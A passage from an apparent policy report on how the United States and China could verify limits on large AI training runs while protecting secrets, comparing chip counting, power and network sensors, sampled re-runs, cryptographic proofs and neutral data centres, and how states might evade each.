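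The optimistic case rests on the equipment AI needs. Harack and colleagues compare AI with cyber weapons, which someone can write on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. When they wrote, training even a moderately significant AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars and required buildings that anyone can see. The chip supply chain is also very narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. If a monitor knows roughly how many chips a country has, every chip it can account for leaves fewer for a secret training run.

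Vaynman and Volpe doubt that such bottlenecks help much, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. DeepSeek's success shows that a narrow supply chain did not stop China from making good models, but counting chips is easier than withholding them. Epoch AI already estimates Huawei's output from its supply of a special kind of memory. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. An inspector who discovered Huawei's memory shortage would therefore be giving Washington information that is already public.

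Harack and colleagues say that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is unrelated to the agreement, and how much the other side already knows. They therefore think workable arrangements are likely for most of the agreements they study, including rules on computing in data centres, but they expect inspecting AI inside weapons to remain politically very difficult. They say that nobody could verify the data-centre rules today, and that making this possible would take a few years of serious work. In their view, earlier pessimists overlooked techniques that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets.

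Daley is less confident, placing frontier computing somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, which is not. The bigger worry is that the problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and the deal's opponents within the rival state will have a reason to demand more access. Daley calls it conjecture whether any system could separate proof of compliance from secrets when facing a determined state.

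The disagreement is mostly about equipment that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues have a plausible design, and Daley has a plausible account of how governments would argue over it, but neither can point to a real inspection of a rival's AI laboratory. For now, a rule on large training runs seems easier to monitor than Vaynman and Volpe's category suggests, provided inspectors only need to check where the chips are. Checking what the chips have computed would expose about as much as Vaynman and Volpe say.

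### Smaller sites and cheaper training

Two trends could undermine the optimistic case. The first is that the same computation needs less electricity every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* gives a rate of about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, which would cut the hypothetical cluster's demand from 150 megawatts to under 40 in three years. In Epoch AI's figures, computing power equal to 100,000 H100s already takes only about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2, and a site that small would be hard to find. Horinger's less efficient Huawei chips would need about 210 megawatts for the same computing power. A secret American site would therefore be harder to spot than a Chinese one of the same capacity.

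A determined state could also hide the power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for unexplained loads on the electricity grid, but notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might generate the power in secret. Upkeep is harder to hide. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. The need for upkeep is the main reason they think a secret cluster is unlikely on the seabed and more plausible underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. A cluster in either of those places would still need technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

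A cheat could instead spread the run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this would lose little efficiency, citing Google's Gemini models and some research from 2024, though they chose the assumption partly to make their own task harder. They answer that a monitor could check small jobs at random. If a cheat split a run into 1,000 jobs and the monitor examined 1% of all jobs, it would almost certainly pick at least one of the cheat's. With 100 jobs, the chance would be about 63%. But the monitor would have to inspect the job's workload to recognise it as part of a larger run, and it could sample jobs only at sites it knew about.

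The other trend is better training methods, which let a developer get the same abilities from fewer operations. If methods became three times as efficient, a run of about 3.3×10²⁵ operations would produce the abilities that once took 10²⁶, and the developer would not have to declare it. Daley points out that some newer models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

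So far, the largest AI projects have become easier to see. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the most dangerous models always come from the biggest training runs, a monitor can concentrate on a few enormous sites and raise the inspection threshold as they grow. Monitoring a fixed level of ability is getting harder, because each year a state can reach it with fewer chips in a smaller building. To keep monitoring that level, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more companies and ordinary computing under inspection. They would also need to know how efficient the other side's training had become, which is one of the things it would most want to keep secret.

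## Ways to verify AI limits while keeping secrets

Inspectors who could read a laboratory's code and copy its models would learn whether the laboratory was keeping an agreement, but they would also learn how to match its capabilities. Several research groups are therefore designing tools that would show a monitor whether a training run complied while revealing little else. In the bargaining model, such tools would raise the chance of detecting cheating without improving the monitor's prospects in a conflict. The trade-off for AI could then be mild, even though laboratories' secrets are so valuable.

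The table compares six approaches. Its last column mostly follows Baker and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Approach | What the monitor learns | What may still leak | Whom or what each side must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Number, type and location | Layout and cabling | The host: visiting inspectors. The monitor: that chips stay put between visits | Could start now |
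| Separate buildings for AI and military computing | Which sites need inspection | The size of the military sites, if the host lists them | The monitor: that exempt sites stay small | Needs construction, but no new technology |
| Chips report their own use | Which code and data produced a model | Anything the chip fails to protect | Both: the chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but not secure against states |
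| Sensors or network taps outside the chips | Power use or data traffic | Work patterns, perhaps a model's design | Both: the devices and the analysis | Laboratory tests |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Whatever gets out of the facility | Both: the facility's computers and guards | Nobody has built the facility |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a particular statement is true | Whatever the statement itself implies | Both: the mathematics and the software | Very slow for large models |

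### Counting chips and moving the sensitive ones

The simplest plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. A more advanced plan would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a signal and its reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Inspectors would learn roughly where the chip was without entering the building. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

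The count would have to be very accurate. If chips run at a fifth of an H100's maximum speed, about 7,900 of them can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. In a country with two million such chips, inspectors could account for 99.6% of them and still miss enough for an undeclared run.

Keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, would reduce what inspectors see by accident. If the chips had their own building, an inspector could count them without walking past a radar workshop. But armed forces also use AI and would want some sites exempt. An exempt site with fewer than 7,900 chips could not finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year, though several such sites working together could. Separation also would not protect the secrets of the training run itself.

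*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to rule out large training runs without reading any code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out short texts. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the same speed per chip as before, one group would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

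That would work for chips that a developer says it uses only to serve customers. It would not work for a declared training run, which needs the fast links, and better methods of training over slow links could make the measure less effective.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of chip tracking and inspections, considers only whether such measures are technically feasible. It leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that a government worried about spying would raise.

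### One declared run under the six-layer design

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer is meant to be able to check the whole agreement, so that the others can still do so if one fails.

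Suppose an American laboratory declares a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, and China is the monitor. The laboratory has to report what it owns and what it plans to compute, but it does not have to hand over the model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a version in which the laboratory gives the monitor only cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but the laboratory cannot later swap in a different file, because the string would no longer match.

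China would then want to know whether the laboratory had described the run accurately. In the on-chip layer, the chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced the model. In the network layer, devices record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and software checks whether it fits the declared work. The third layer combines power sensors with re-running parts of the training.

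The re-running would happen in a facility that both governments guard. China would supply and secure the computers, so that it could trust the results. The United States would control the exits, search the staff and block radio signals, so that only the agreed answer got out. But the laboratory probably wrote its code for Nvidia chips, so China would have to either use American chips that it might not trust or ask the laboratory to convert the code.

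The monitor would need to repeat only part of the run. Say the laboratory had divided the run into 10,000 intervals of about four minutes and invented the results of 100 of them. Re-running 300 randomly chosen intervals would give a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. This would take 3% of the original computing, or 3,000 chips for 29 days.

Faked results can be hard to detect by re-running the work. The re-run result may only approximately match the original, which leaves some room for deception, and a host might be able to construct convincing results for work it never did. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. There has been some progress on matching re-run results to the originals. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a demonstration that AI inference, the work of answering users' requests, can be reproduced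 exactly.

The facility could also test whether a declared model has the properties a rule requires. For the 10²⁶ rule, a program could calculate the number of operations from the model's structure and the amount of training data, then release only a yes or no.

Next, China would need to know whether the 100,000 chips had done anything else, which the power sensors are meant to detect. Finally, it would need to know whether the United States had hidden other chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in use would be a problem, since nobody kept tracking records for them.

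People could help with verification at every stage. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A government that wanted to cheat would have to keep many people like these quiet or use a small, carefully watched team. A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware, but it works only if someone is willing to talk, and it will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

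A rational state that wanted to cheat would do so at the stage with the weakest monitoring. If China had a 99% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the United States would hide a cluster. Adding verification methods makes this harder, since two independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding the cluster would together have a 75% chance. But each extra device or interview is also another way for secrets to leak, so redundancy helps meet the transparency requirement while making the security requirement harder to meet.

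*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on access, arguing that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspections could probably detect violations as well, but much of the technology's purpose was to avoid needing access that the host would refuse for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

Both reports say most of the technical tools need more work. Baker and colleagues think states could probably bypass the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They are especially doubtful about today's chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that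 the chip security cloud companies sell falls well short of what would resist a state with physical access, but that the gap is narrowing.

### What a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the supply cable does not depend on the host's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing a host could hide from even a perfect meter.

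The host can hide work because some operations use less energy than others. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, an operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A monitor who doesn't know the true figure has to accept total energy use based on 2.19 picojoules per operation. The host can do the declared work at 1.10 and use the remaining energy for hidden operations in an 8-bit format, which need only about 0.51 each. Each declared operation therefore frees enough energy for about two hidden ones.

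Hidden work also takes time. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can be no more than the smaller of these two amounts, measured as shares of the same capacity:

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first is the energy limit, where the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second is the time limit, where the 2 appears because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as operations in the declared format. The limits meet when h is about 0.42, where the hidden work is 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

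This is an upper bound that a real cheat might not reach. But a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. The bound falls to 0.059 if the monitor can re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed and the host accepts the strictest set of limits the researchers considered.

Even a margin of error of 0.059 may be too large for the 10²⁶ rule. If it also applied to newer chips, 5.9% of the 100,000-chip cluster's peak capacity would be enough for an undeclared run in about 98 days, or about nine days at Colossus 2. A power meter could therefore rule out very large violations, but as AI sites grow, more computing could go undetected within the same margin of error.

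A sensor can also measure the pattern of the current instead of the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the pattern of the current when the chip was idle or serving users, and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

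The program achieved these results without learning from any examples of training, which makes them more impressive. Earlier detectors did learn from such examples, but they did badly against some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson reports that detection fell to 43% for one disguise in a study by Rahman and Tajdari. Kimpson also reports that it fell to between 48% and 88% in a study by Gargiulo and Kulp, where a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

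The weak point is that the monitor has to record permitted work on the host's own chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one of the disguised runs completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

The experiment also used one chip, a small model and a host that did not adjust its disguises to the detector. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitor could ignore alarms unless they occurred on many chips at once, but a cheat might then spread out its work.

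### Watching what leaves the cluster

A secret run is of little use to the host unless its results leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world, which avoids attaching a device to every chip. This could be easier than tapping the connections between chips. Baker and colleagues say a complete tap of those connections would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware.

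*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a check in which all traffic passes through the monitor's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data but cannot read it. Later the monitor picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. The better the prediction, the less room the host has to smuggle out other results in its ordinary traffic.

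The rate at which a host could hide data matters a lot. At a megabyte a second, it could smuggle out a trillion-byte model in less than 12 days, compared with about 32 years at a kilobyte a second. But a short result, such as a flaw in an enemy's software or the best settings for the next training run, would get through at either rate. The host could also carry out a disk, so the monitor would still need guards or cameras.

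Such equipment might be among the quicker options. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could use and that data centres could fit to their existing chips. However, the paper is a working paper that invites other researchers to say where they disagree.

### Proofs that reveal only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could in principle prove that its training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations while keeping its code, data and model secret. The monitor would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not the laboratory's chips.

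The main difficulty is that cryptographic proofs take a lot of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can need hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with a billion weights. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Proving a month of training on 100,000 chips would take far more computation.

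Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with checks on samples of the computation, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. These checks give weaker evidence because they rely on the statistical behaviour of AI models. They also intended the method for cloud customers who want to confirm that they got the model they paid for. A government hiding a training run would try harder to evade the checks than a company cutting its costs.

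Confidential computing is faster and already on sale. The chip encrypts data so that nobody, including the chip's owner, can read it, and runs only a program that all parties have approved. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each organisation had data it wanted to protect. They inspected the code together and then ran it on data from more than one of them without revealing it to the others.

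This working prototype shows that outsiders can test a model without taking a copy. But the participants were cooperating. The method also relies on the chip's own security, so a Chinese monitor would have to trust an American chip's reports about an American laboratory.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Vaynman raised a general objection to such hopes in a 2021 article, "Better Monitoring and Better Spying". Tools that detect more violations also tend to collect more secrets. A state will therefore want proof that it can control what the monitor collects, not just a promise that the monitor will ignore everything irrelevant.

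Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. A probe near the chip could therefore help a monitor both check for training and copy a design.

Daley turns Vaynman's concern into a requirement called filterability. The system must separate the fact of compliance from all other information, and the host must be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

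Releasing only yes-or-no answers helps protect the host's secrets. A trillion-byte model contains eight trillion bits, and each answer reveals at most one, so nobody could steal the model through a thousand answers. A training method is more exposed, because twenty well-chosen questions can identify one setting among a million possibilities. The host would therefore want to approve the questions in advance, but a host that knows the questions can prepare a run that passes them. Harack adds that the monitor's tests may be secret too, since a test of whether a model could help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

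Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes one solution, an information barrier, a sealed system that records a detailed spectrum and protects the data inside. But a full spectrum holds so much data that it is hard to prove it contains no secrets. The method proposed in the paper counts neutrons only within a few narrow time windows. It never records a full spectrum, so there is less to hide. The equivalent for AI would be a sensor too crude to reveal a model's design but still able to detect a forbidden run, if such a sensor is possible.

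Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. This suggests that researchers can test filterability. Daley does not think the work shows that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

If the host isn't convinced, it will allow less access, which leads to doubt and new demands in what Daley calls a feedback loop. Suppose the United States let China re-run only 10 intervals of the declared run instead of 300. China's chance of picking at least one faked interval would fall from 95% to about 10%, and opponents of the deal in Beijing could reasonably demand the full logs.

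Daley suggests slowing the loop by having experts from both countries test the equipment before negotiating positions become fixed. They would measure what each device detects and what secret information it leaks, and new demands for access would have to be based on these tests. The precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban, but, as Daley says, AI policy can't wait that long.

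### When the monitoring equipment is the threat

A government that lets a rival's device into its data centre has to worry that the device contains a hidden transmitter, or a way to damage the chips or shut them down. American technicians did something similar in Iraq, where they hid antennas in equipment for the UN inspectors' cameras.

Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs, which both countries would examine and use in identical form. The host could oversee their manufacture, scan each one and take a random sample apart. It could also keep them disconnected from the internet and limit how much data they send out. The monitor worries that the host will alter the devices or feed them false readings, so it would want tamper-evident cases and regular checks on some of them.

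These precautions partly conflict. Publishing a design helps the host confirm that it contains nothing hidden, but also helps the host look for ways to evade it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. This compromise is reasonable between partners, but a rival will probably assume the worst about the secret details.

The danger is greater if the equipment can enforce the agreement as well as check it. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would refuse to run without proof of compliance. This would deal with hidden clusters very effectively, but whoever controlled the permissions could switch off another country's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce the risk. The host could instead issue the permissions itself while the monitor watches, so the monitor could see a violation but couldn't block anything.

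### Whether a hostile state would trust the system

Harack makes the most optimistic case, arguing that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without having to "spill their secrets". A human inspector remembers what is in the room, but both sides can examine a computer program in advance to make sure it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. Harack thinks the method in the OpenMined pilot could already work on a large scale for commercial models.

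Harack is much more cautious about state secrets. Companies built confidential computing to sell cloud services, and Harack says it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. The proposed answer is a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee. While training a model, the host would give the monitor commitments to its data. It would later bring the real data to the neutral centre, where a program would confirm that the data matched the commitments and then check the data against the rules.

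A neutral data centre improves on the arrangement in Iraq because the host could physically control what left the building. The UN inspectors in Iraq depended on American eavesdropping equipment, so Iraq could not know where the results went. The design also fits rivals' apparent preference for checking each other over trusting someone else. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in bilateral agreements, the parties themselves carried out 58 of 61 verification mechanisms.

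But the centre would concentrate a country's most valuable secrets in one place that its rival helped to build. A single theft could end the host's lead, while the benefits of verification would arrive slowly. The research field is still small enough for much of it to meet in one place. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended an event in May on producing evidence about AI systems without full access.

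Harack's argument is therefore convincing for companies and regulators, and perhaps for friendly governments. It is less convincing for rivals, because nobody has tested the design under attack. The results so far come from a cooperative pilot, a few chips in laboratories and calculations about systems that don't exist. An intelligence agency could advise against the equipment simply because it couldn't rule out a leak.

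A useful next test would reward one team for hiding a training run on a real cluster and another for stealing secrets through the monitoring equipment. Most published experiments measure the risk of hidden training runs. Governments would need figures for both risks to tell how severe the trade-off is.

### What no device can settle

Even excellent equipment would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much they could accept, as they do with nuclear treaties. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what a monitor might consider enough. A state that feared a decisive Chinese or American lead might want 99%. Negotiators would also have to decide how large an undeclared run must be before the system has to detect it, how quickly it must be detected, and when several smaller runs count as one.

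They would also need a plan for ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and later demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. If a false alarm could trigger a pause, it would set back an innocent laboratory in a close race, and a rival might welcome that.

A verification device also cannot give the leading country a reason to want an agreement. The 10²⁶ rule would only require the United States and China to announce their training runs. Both would keep spending on AI, so the rule would save them little, mainly the cost of reacting hurriedly to surprises. If the leading country expected its lead to last, that saving might not make up for the warning its announcements gave its rival. A cap on training runs would save more money, but the leading country would have to give up some of its lead.
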